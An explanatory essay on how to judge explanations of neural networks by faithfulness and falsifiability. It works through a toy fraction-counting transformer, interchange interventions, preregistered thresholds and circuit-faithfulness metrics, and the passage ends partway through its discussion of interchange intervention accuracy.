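# Faithfulness and falsifiability as criteria for explanations of neural networks, and how to check them on networks that run known algorithms

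## Networks, explanations and what it means to check one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, and an automatic training process sets those numbers. People design the training process, but they do not write the steps the trained network follows to translate a sentence or sort a list, and they usually do not know them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps from the network's internals. The explanations it produces are claims about which parts of a network compute what, and how these computations produce the network's behaviour.

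Two criteria matter most when checking such a claim. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the network actually computes. It is *falsifiable* if some possible experimental result would show it to be wrong. Applying either criterion requires some terms for what is inside a network. Researchers usually study the transformer, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

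### The transformer as a graph

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers). That vector is the initial value of the *residual stream*, a running total that the network keeps at each position in the sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the whole architecture in terms of this stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by adding its result. The stream does no processing of its own, so it works as a shared channel between layers.

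Two kinds of component do the reading and writing. An *attention head* moves information between positions: at each position it gives a weight to the current and earlier positions and brings in a weighted mix of what it finds there. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs simply add up. An *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what the stream holds there with a nonlinear function. If $h_\ell$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, then Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update, leaving out a normalisation step, as

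$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

At the end, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the components have added. A last linear map turns this sum into a score for each possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that the scores therefore split into one direct contribution per component, which is why it makes sense to ask what a single head did. A head can also affect the scores indirectly, through later components that read its output.

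*Weights* are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the numbers that the network's components compute for a particular input. A researcher can read and change both exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find it strange for a science to have exact measurements and perfectly reproducible experiments but still lack understanding.

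A transformer can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its heads and MLPs, with an arrow from each node to every later node that can read its output. Because everything goes through the residual stream, the arrows also join layers that are far apart, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains. For example, a head in layer 1 can feed an MLP in layer 20 directly. Researchers can also choose finer or coarser nodes, such as single neurons or whole layers. A *circuit* is a subset of the nodes and arrows that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise refers to components *hypothesized* to drive the behaviour.

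Nodes can also be smaller than components. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so much recent work looks for *features* instead. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, in the simplest case a direction. Its activation predicts a concept, and changing it changes how that concept shows up in the model's behaviour. They warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

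### One task, two algorithms

A very small task shows most of the difficulties: *at each position, give the fraction of tokens so far that are x*. For the input x a c x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) uses this task as its main example and turns a short program for it directly into the weights of a transformer.

At least two algorithms can compute the fraction of tokens so far that are x's. The *averaging* algorithm marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, then averages the markers over the positions so far. The *counting* algorithm keeps a count of the x's so far and divides it by the position.

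| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Averaging: marker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Averaging: mean of the markers so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Counting: number of x's so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Counting: number divided by position | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the transformer of Lindner and colleagues, one MLP writes the marker into the residual stream, and one attention head averages it. They did not build the counting version, but they describe a way for a transformer to count, and the remaining step would be simple to add. A head would attend equally to every x so far and to a special token at the start of the sequence, picking up a 1 from the start token and a 0 from each x. With *w* x's so far, its output would be 1/(1 + *w*). One MLP can turn this back into *w*, and another can look up *w* divided by the position.

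The two networks give the same answer on every input, so someone who sees only their answers can learn the *task* but not which *algorithm* produced them. The distinction goes back to David Marr, who in 1982 separated three levels at which one can understand an information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. For a neural network, the lowest level is matrix multiplication, which is fully known. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the target of interpretability at the middle level, where matching outputs are not enough if the algorithms differ.

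This happens in trained networks too. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person might do this with ordinary carrying, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

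In a subtler case, Lindner and colleagues took a transformer built to sort numbers and trained a compressed copy of it, penalizing differences from the original's layer-by-layer outputs. The copy sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8 (1 means the vectors point the same way). The original stores each token's target position as a row of zeros with a 1 in the right slot, while the copy seems to store it as a single number. Lindner and colleagues count this as a departure from the program, though it could also be seen as the same algorithm in another notation. Whether it is a departure depends on how much detail the program was meant to specify.

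### Reaching inside

To tell averaging from counting, one has to change the activations. The simpler way is *ablation*, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input, and seeing what changes. Replacing the marker in the averaging network with zeros makes the network output 0 at every position. Replacing it with its average over a dataset in which a quarter of the tokens are x makes the network output 1/4 at every position. In both cases the output stops depending on the input, so the marker matters, but this alone doesn't show what the network uses it for.

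Ablation also defines what it means to run a circuit "by itself". The researcher fixes everything outside the circuit at zero or at average values, then checks whether the behaviour remains.

An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, is more targeted. The researcher runs the network on a *base* input but sets chosen activations to the values they take on a *source* input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal definition. The documentation of *pyvene* (2024), a software library for such experiments, gives a simple example. The base is "The capital of Spain is", the source is "The capital of Italy is", and the researcher replaces three numbers in the output of GPT-2's first MLP, at one token, with their values from the source input. If the model's answer then moved from Madrid towards Rome, that would be evidence that those three numbers carry information about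 the country.

In the fraction task, we can use x a c x as the base and x x x as the source, and copy the attention head's output at position 3 of the source into position 4 of the base, where the correct answer is 1/2. In the averaging network, the head's output is already the final answer, which is 1 at position 3 of x x x, so the network now answers 1. In the counting network, the copied value is 1/4. The next MLP converts it to a count of 3, which is then divided by the position, 4, so the network answers 3/4. This one experiment distinguishes two networks that give the same answers on all ordinary inputs.

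### An explanation, the method behind it, and the test

Explanations, explanation methods and tests are easy to confuse. An *explanation* is a statement about one network, such as "This head averages the markers." An *explanation method* is a procedure that takes a network and returns an explanation. A *test* is an experiment or score used to judge an explanation or an explanation method.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a well-known method for finding circuits. The researcher picks a behaviour, a dataset that brings it out, and a level of detail for the graph. ACDC then works backwards from the output node, removing as many incoming arrows at each node as it can without hurting performance on a chosen metric. A threshold controls how sparse the result will be.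 The remaining circuit is the explanation. To evaluate it, Conmy and colleagues compare its output probabilities with those of the full network using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

That comparison tests one circuit in one network. A good result shows that the circuit reproduces the network's outputs on this dataset, which is weaker than showing that ACDC finds the right circuit in general. If the search uses the same quantity to decide which arrows to remove, a good final value is also partly a product of the search's design. Judging the method requires an independent check, such as a set of networks in which somebody has put a known circuit. Lindner and colleagues report that Conmy and colleagues used transformers from Tracr in this way. Even a method with a good record can return a wrong explanation of the next network, and a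 badly chosen test can give a correct explanation a bad score.

Many methods also return only part of an explanation. A circuit shows where a computation happens, but somebody still has to work out what each part computes. *MechRL* (2026), which uses a reinforcement-learning agent to search for circuits, states that it automates only the search, not the interpretation of the components. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls finding a circuit first and interpreting it afterward "where-then-what". The reverse, "what-then-where", starts from a candidate algorithm, such as averaging, and looks for activations that behave like its intermediate values. The difference affects what can be checked, because a circuit alone makes no claim about intermediate values that an experiment could contradict.

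### Faithful without falsifiable, and the reverse

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two strengths of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if, when run as a model, it gives the same outputs as the network. It has *explanatory faithfulness* if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's activations over a given set of data. For a network that averages, the counting algorithm has perfect behavioural faithfulness but lacks explanatory faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is a matter of degree, and an explanation may have it on some inputs but not on others.

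The sequel to that paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), calls for explanations to be falsifiable, meaning that they yield testable predictions. This demand is older than most current methods. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuitions drawn from individual examples, and that this had in some cases already led to illusory progress. They wanted researchers to use intuition as a starting point for falsifiable hypotheses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) credits causal and mechanistic work with stating such hypotheses more often, but still finds that many current interpretations fall short.

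Neither faithfulness nor falsifiability implies the other. Suppose the network we are studying averages, and somebody claims that its attention head outputs 1/(1 + *w*) and that a later MLP divides the recovered count by the position. This claim is precise enough to test. It predicts 3/4 in the interchange experiment, but the network outputs 1, so the claim is false. Somebody else claims that the network combines information from the current and earlier tokens to compute the fraction. This is true, but it is equally true of the counting network and any other network that does the task, so no experiment on a network that gets the answers right could count against it.

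Someone checking an explanation, or the method that produced it, first states the claim so that a result could contradict it, and picks a measure of faithfulness that fits the claim. She then decides whether the check needs a network with a known algorithm. If it does, she builds one, or works out how much she can establish about a network that learned its own algorithm. She scores the method against the known answer and works out what score to expect by chance. The result's implications for a language model are worth considering only after these steps.

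## How to state an explanation so that it can be proved wrong

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, and that a statement is about reality only to the extent that an observation could refute it. One failed test can prove a general claim false, but no number of successful tests can prove it true. A claim therefore gains support when it rules out results that might well have occurred, and people look for those results without finding them.

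Leavitt and Morcos open their 2020 paper on falsifiable interpretability with Popper's criterion and list what keeps the field from meeting it. They think the main obstacle is that researchers rarely state a specific hypothesis along with the result that would count against it. Visualizations make this worse, because a striking picture of what a neuron responds to makes people feel they understand it whether or not the picture is accurate. Researchers also tend to skip checking whether the property they measure matters to the network. They judge by eye where they could measure, and they seldom test whether an explanation helps its users. The paper's two case studies cover single neurons and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision. Many saliency maps look almost the same after someone randomizes the network's weights.

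### One hypothesis in four versions

Some neurons are *feature-selective*, meaning they respond much more strongly to one feature, such as curves, than to others. Leavitt and Morcos rewrite an idea about these neurons three times.

The very weak version is that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how a network functions. No experiment can test this claim, because nobody has said what a network would look like if these neurons were not its foundation.

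In the weak version, if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. This prediction is concrete and could turn out to be false, but it's very easy to satisfy. A few selective neurons would turn up by chance, the hypothesis doesn't specify how many to expect, and a network could contain such neurons without depending on them.

The average version replaces "important" with "necessary to maximize test accuracy" and includes a causal experiment, in which ablating single selective neurons should reduce accuracy. It still doesn't specify how large the drop should be, so any drop would support it, even one that ablating random neurons would also produce.

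The strong version also predicts the size of the effect and includes a rival hypothesis. Ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. The rival hypothesis is that the network relies on selectivity spread across many neurons. In that case, removing a curve direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, should do more damage than removing single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos add that this version separates necessity from sufficiency, but that claim seems too strong. Both experiments only remove parts of the network, and Leavitt and Morcos point out in the same paper that ablating single neurons cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient.

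Researchers had run the average version of the experiment many times, with conflicting results. Some found that highly selective units mattered no more than others, while a group that ablated many units together found selectivity mildly helpful. Redundancy may explain the conflict. If several neurons represent the same property, ablating any one of them changes little, even when the network depends on that property.

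Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore intervened on training instead. They studied *class* selectivity in image-recognition networks, which they measured for each unit as

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. They then added the network's average score to the training objective, with a factor that let them push selectivity up or down.

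In a network trained on the CIFAR10 image set, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not reduce test accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by around 2%. In a larger network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. The experimenters also checked that the networks had not simply moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Selectivity was largely unnecessary to the networks' performance, although many researchers had treated it as an account of what these networks do.

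In a later paper, however, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), suppressing selectivity from the first epoch (one pass through the training data) impaired accuracy throughout training. The two findings may differ because of the strength of the penalty or the choice of network. Either way, even the strong version needs to specify whether "necessary" means necessary in the finished network or while it learns, and at what level of selectivity.

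Leavitt and Morcos accept that researchers cannot write such a hypothesis at the start of a project, because they have to explore a network before they know which neuron or head to name. They note that an interpretability method can be useful for suggesting a hypothesis that another method then tests. The test must use new evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's *accuracy*, its fit to the data used to develop it, from its *fruitfulness*, its fit to data that nobody had when they came up with it. Machine-learning researchers make the same distinction between training data and test data. Someone looking for a circuit can explore one set of prompts freely, then write the claim down and test it on prompts that played no part in the search.

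### Writing the claim down

Suppose somebody has explored a network that does the fraction task and now believes that an attention head averages a marker computed earlier. To make this belief testable, she has to write down six things.

- **The component.** The marker that the first MLP writes into the residual stream, and the head that reads it.
- **The intervention.** An interchange intervention on the marker at every position, which leaves the rest of the stream alone.
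- **The predicted output.** At each position, the average of the swapped-in markers so far.
- **The threshold.** The output lies within 0.05 of the prediction in at least 95% of cases.
- **The inputs covered.** All sequences of four tokens made up of x, a and c.
- **The rival.** The head reads the tokens directly. This is possible because the residual stream still contains the original token vectors.

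With x a c x as the base and a x x a as the source, the two hypotheses give these predictions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base token | x | a | c | x |
| Marker from a x x a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claim: the head averages the marker | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Rival: the head reads the tokens | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The hypotheses make different predictions only at positions 1 and 3, so the researcher should score only those positions. If she scored all four, a network that ignores the marker would still get half of them "right". At positions 1 and 3, the predictions differ by at least 1/4 for any pair of four-token inputs, so with a tolerance of 0.05, no output can match both. Both hypotheses would fail if the head drew equally on the marker and the tokens, because it would then output 1/2 at every position.

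The choice of source also matters. The source a a a x would separate the hypotheses at all four positions, since the claim then predicts 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. But a network broken by the intervention might also output zeros, whereas it would be unlikely to output 2/3 by accident. With inputs this short, the researcher does not have to choose, because there are only 81 inputs and all 6,561 pairs of base and source can be run. In 625 of these pairs the markers are identical, so the swap changes nothing and the pair does not test the claim.

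A test can rule out only the rival explanations that predict a different result, so passing this one would not establish the whole claim. A network that *counts* might also find its x's through the marker, and with the markers from a x x a it would give exactly the same answers as the averaging network. The marker swap tests where the head gets its information. To test what the head does with that information, the researcher needs the earlier experiment of copying the head's output between positions.

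*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes something close to this list for the whole field. Every claim would consist of nodes, edges, interventions and quantitative outcomes, in a format that lets software recompute the scores. The paper acknowledges that some thresholds depend on the case. In the fraction task, the rival provides a natural threshold, but most claims about language models don't predict an exact number, so the researcher has to justify the threshold some other way.

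Claims about language models also require much more detail about the intervention. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, including the ablation method and the evaluation metric, and took every setting from published software. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour sits and how many components it involves. Two combinations of settings gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the circuits) placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it mainly in late ones. This is only one model and one task, but here "the circuit sits in the early layers" is hardly a testable claim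 unless it includes the settings under which it should hold.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. They define the field as producing explanations that are *model-level* (about the network itself and not the software around it), *ontic* (referring to things that really exist in the network), *causal-mechanistic* (tracing a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect) and *falsifiable*. By this definition, a vague story about a network falls outside the field rather than being a weak example of it.

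*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* aims to use explanations to evaluate models, for instance to find out whether a model reaches good answers by a faulty method. It argues that claims used this way must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure. A reproducible claim identifies the same mechanism from run to run and on unfamiliar inputs. A predictive claim specifies what the network will do under untested conditions.

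The paper gives an example with the same structure as the marker swap. A translation model's training data contains male doctors, but no female doctors and no other men. One neuron drives the choice of masculine word forms. It may respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or to men, which would not. Both readings predict the same activations on the training data, just as the two hypotheses about the head make the same predictions at positions 2 and 4. Telling them apart requires an input with a female doctor or a man in another profession.

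The paper also rates four families of methods against the three standards, and none meets them all. Attention visualizations fail all three. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, clearly pass only on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which are forced to reason through concepts labelled by experts, clearly pass only on falsifiability. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are a position paper's judgement, not experimental results. They also apply to whole families, although a researcher can state a sharp or a vague claim with almost any of these methods.

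### Fixing the threshold in advance

A threshold tests an explanation only if the researcher sets it before seeing the result. In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026), an independent researcher, set four thresholds for an explanation of a small transformer. The transformer had learned to read sequences of three kinds of brackets and, at each position, output the bracket's type, the nesting depth and whether the sequence was still valid. The explanation was a simplified, annotated version of the network that could itself run as a model.

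| What the test compares | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of explanation and network (mean KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
| Weights, after alignment (largest mean squared error) | below 0.001 | Passed by construction |
| Predicted and measured effects of setting a component to its average (correlation) | above 0.99 | Passed by construction |
| Predicted and measured losses from ablating a component (correlation) | above 0.99 | Passed by construction |

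The first row shows why the threshold should be set in advance. The mean divergence of 0.00017 failed it, but without a threshold it would have been easy to call such a small number a match. The passes in the other three rows were guaranteed. McCann had built the explanation from the network's own weights, so the weights had to agree, and the method for predicting the effects of interventions was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. McCann states this openly and tells readers not to count these passes as evidence. The tests were informative only on networks retrained with different random seeds, where they clearly failed, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69.

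Failures like these are more believable when the researcher had hoped for a different result. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of features in Google's Gemma model, fixed its hypotheses, analysis and decision rule in writing before anyone inspected the measurements, and found the opposite of what it had set out to support.

### When a prediction fails

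A failed prediction doesn't always refute the claim, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the experiment, including that the tool works properly. The failure shows only that the claim or at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

McCann originally planned to predict the effects of interventions with *attribution patching*, which estimates them from gradients and so avoids running each one. Over five training runs, the correlation between these estimates and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and it was negative in three runs. McCann attributes this to gradients becoming small and noisy near the end of training, which makes extrapolating from them over a large change unreliable. Anyone who relied on the estimates alone might have rejected a correct explanation. McCann could locate the fault because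 the true effects were available for comparison. But the replacement method matches the measurements by mathematical necessity, so the new test could not fail.

Tools can also wrongly support a claim. *Position* (2026) cites a finding that patching a chosen direction can mislead, because the behaviour may depend on a different direction. It recommends that authors who make causal claims list the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

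For the marker swap, two controls cover the most likely faults. Replacing each marker with its own value should change nothing. Replacing the *entire* residual stream after the first MLP with its values from a x x a should produce the answers for a x x a, whatever algorithm the network uses. If either control fails, the experiment is broken and doesn't test the claim. If both succeed and the marker swap still has no effect, that is evidence against the claim. A defender can suggest that the head reads a second copy of the marker from somewhere else, but the original claim was that it reads this one.

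That defence raises a different worry, that people can rescue almost any claim by narrowing it afterwards. Sometimes narrowing is correct. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes an SAE feature for refusing requests, which researchers had found using chat-formatted text and which failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The claim "this feature represents refusal in chats" may well be true even though "this feature represents refusal" is false. The problem arises when people replace the broader claim with the narrower one without saying so, and give the narrower one the credit that the broader one had. McCann argues for setting thresholds in advance because a claim that misses one "cannot be silently re-scoped".

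Even McCann's paper is not fully consistent about its deviations from the plan. It describes a change in how the network was trained as the project's only deviation, and the first threshold would have been out of reach without that change. But it also reports replacing the planned prediction method and the planned way of writing the explanation. Readers can see all three changes, which is the purpose of having a plan, but they have to count them themselves.

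*Evaluating Explanations* offers a way to tell a good revision from a rescue. Following the physicist David Deutsch, it values explanations that are *hard to vary*, and it scores an explanation $E$ as

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers this score. Suppose that an exception takes 20 bits to state and improves the fit by only 5 bits. The score drops by 15, so the exception costs more than it explains. In practice the number depends on how one measures complexity, and the paper admits that different measures can rank explanations differently.

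A simpler rule, which doesn't require the formula, is to treat the narrowed claim as a new claim. If the averaging claim holds for sequences of up to ten tokens and fails beyond that, the researcher can restrict it to those sequences, but she should record that the original claim failed. She then needs to test the new claim on short sequences she has not yet used, and preferably also predict what the head does from the eleventh token on.

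## How to measure whether an explanation is faithful

Setting a threshold for faithfulness requires a numerical measure, and researchers have proposed many. These measures can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Some common tests measure how convincing people find an explanation rather than how faithful it is.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have one property without the other. For example, someone could train a text generator on explanations written by people and attach it to a classifier. The generator's output would sound like human reasoning, but nothing in the training would tie that output to what the classifier did. A plausible but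 unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind for a judge who relies on it to understand a program that predicts reoffending.

Testing whether an explanation helps its users doesn't show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

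Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use people's ratings of explanations. It should not use the correct answers to the task either, because a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation rather than a property of the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still relies on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, and adds that a check is useful only if it could have refuted the explanation.

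Mechanistic explanations can also be plausible but unfaithful. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and published seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed contradict each other.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

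### Equal outputs, different steps

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the existing tests, without endorsing them. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The averaging and counting networks are a counterexample, since they give the same answers on every input by different steps. Under this assumption, a method that correctly reported "averaging" for one and "counting" for the other would count as unfaithful, because it gave different explanations of models that make the same decisions.

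The distinction that Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness avoids this, since two networks can agree in their outputs and still need different explanations of their steps. Suppose the network averages and somebody explains it as counting, so that the attention head should output 1/(1 + *w*) after *w* x's. For the input x a c x, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
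|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, from the network and from the explanation | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Head's output in the network | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Head's output according to the explanation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The answers agree at every position, but the head's outputs agree only at position 2.

Such a direct comparison is rarely possible, because most explanations don't predict raw activations. For example, an explanation may describe a head as computing a count without specifying which vector represents the number 3. A network might also carry out the predicted steps but encode the values differently, as the compressed sorting network seemed to do. Researchers therefore usually test the steps by swapping activations and comparing the effects.

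Matching outputs can mislead even as a measure of behaviour. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studies *surrogates*, simple models trained to imitate a network. It measures their fit with R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. For a network that predicts medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate had an R² of 0.92 with the network's outputs but only 0.67 with the actual costs. The network's R² with the actual costs was 0.87, and that of a linear model trained directly on the data was 0.78, so the surrogate had lost the network's advantage over a linear model.

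The size of this gap may partly reflect how the models were fitted. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same data, the figures would imply that a linear correction could raise the network's R² to about 0.98, which seems unlikely. Eshbaugh's general point doesn't depend on the exact size of the gap. Fidelity to a model is a poor stand-in for capturing the structure in the data, and a high average fit can miss the part of the behaviour someone wanted to explain. His argument doesn't concern the network's inner steps, which the surrogate doesn't describe.

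### Measures that compare outputs

For a circuit, the usual measure is how much of the network's performance it preserves when it runs by itself. Let $m$ be the average performance on a task. A common choice is the *logit difference*, which is the score (logit) that the network gives to the right answer minus the score it gives to a wrong one. With $M$ for the full network, $C$ for the circuit and $\varnothing$ for the network with everything ablated, the normalised circuit score is

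$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A circuit scores 1 if it performs as well as the network and 0 if it does no better than ablating everything. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this formula with mean ablation in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that about 200 MLP neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were enough for a nearly perfect score on subject-verb agreement.

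The score depends heavily on the ablation. Take a network with a logit difference of 4.0. With mean ablation, suppose the circuit reaches 3.4 and the fully ablated network 1.0. If the researcher instead replaces activations with their values from another input, which is called *resampling*, suppose the circuit reaches 2.2 and the fully ablated network −0.5. The two scores are

$$\frac{3.4 - 1.0}{4.0 - 1.0} = 0.80 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2.2 - (-0.5)}{4.0 - (-0.5)} = 0.60.$$

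The same circuit would pass a threshold of 0.75 with mean ablation and fail it with resample ablation. An average activation preserves whatever the inputs have in common, so the components outside the circuit still help a little. A resampled activation carries the details of another input, which can push the network towards a wrong answer.

A high score also doesn't mean that the circuit is small or that anybody understands it, since the whole network scores 1. Errors on different inputs can cancel out in the average, and several different circuits in one network can score perfectly. A score based on the logit difference also breaks Jacovi and Goldberg's rule about correct answers. When the network makes a mistake, a faithful circuit should make the same mistake, but a circuit that gets the answer right gets a higher $m(C)$.

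*KL divergence* doesn't need the right answer. If $P(t)$ is the probability that the network gives to token $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the probability that the circuit gives to it, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50 and "John" 0.02, while the circuit gives them 0.25 and 0.01 and scales up all the other words equally. The logit difference is about 3.2 in both cases, because "Mary" is 25 times as likely as "John". The KL divergence is about 0.15, so it registers that the circuit has become much less sure that a name comes next. The drawback is that it also registers differences with no bearing on the task, such as how the circuit ranks words that are not names.

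Neither measure detects a backup. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, imagine a network with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. A circuit with only one of them has perfect outputs but leaves out half the mechanism. They therefore require *completeness*, meaning that for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)|$$

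should be small. If a researcher damages the circuit and the network in the same way, their performance should drop by similar amounts.

Arora and colleagues also measure completeness, but more simply. They ablate the whole circuit and put what is left of the network into the score formula in place of $C$, so a perfect result is 0. This checks only the case where $K$ is the entire circuit, and it can miss a partial backup. For example, a task might need part *a* followed by part *b*, in a network with a spare copy of *b* that the circuit leaves out. Removing *a* and *b* together stops the behaviour, so the circuit looks complete. But if only *b* is removed, the circuit fails while the network still works because of the spare. The version from Wang and colleagues would catch this, but a circuit of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets. Researchers can only sample them, so a good result may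 mean that they missed the subsets that would reveal a gap.

*Minimality* is the opposite check, for parts that don't belong in the circuit. For every part $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other parts for which

$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because a part with a backup looks useless until the backup is gone. Minimality says nothing about parts that are missing, and someone has to decide what counts as large. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which turns such criteria into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits, found that two of the circuits approximated the model about as well after losing 20% of their edges.

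All of these measures compare outputs. The explanation that the averaging network works by counting would get a perfect score on each of them if it were run as a model.

### Measures that test the steps

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) tests claims about intermediate values. The researcher chooses which activations stand for which variable of the proposed algorithm, makes the same swap in the network and in the algorithm, and compares the results. If $M_i$ and $A_i$ are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the $i$-th of $n$ swaps,

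$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[M_i = A_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. *Causal Abstraction* supplies the theory behind this, in which an algorithm can be a faithful simplification of a network.

Whether IIA detects a false explanation depends on which swaps we make. Suppose we test the false claim that the head's output in the averaging network represents a count. If we copy the head's output from position 4 of one input to position 4 of another, the network outputs the fraction of x's in the source input. The counting algorithm predicts the source's count divided by 4, which is the same number, so the false explanation gets an IIA of 100% on these swaps.

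If we now copy from position 3 of the source to position 4 of the base, the network outputs the count divided by 3, but the counting algorithm predicts the count divided by 4. These agree only if the first three tokens of the source contain no x, which is true of 8 of the 27 possible sequences of x, a and c. The counting algorithm's IIA therefore falls to 30%, while the averaging explanation's stays at 100%.

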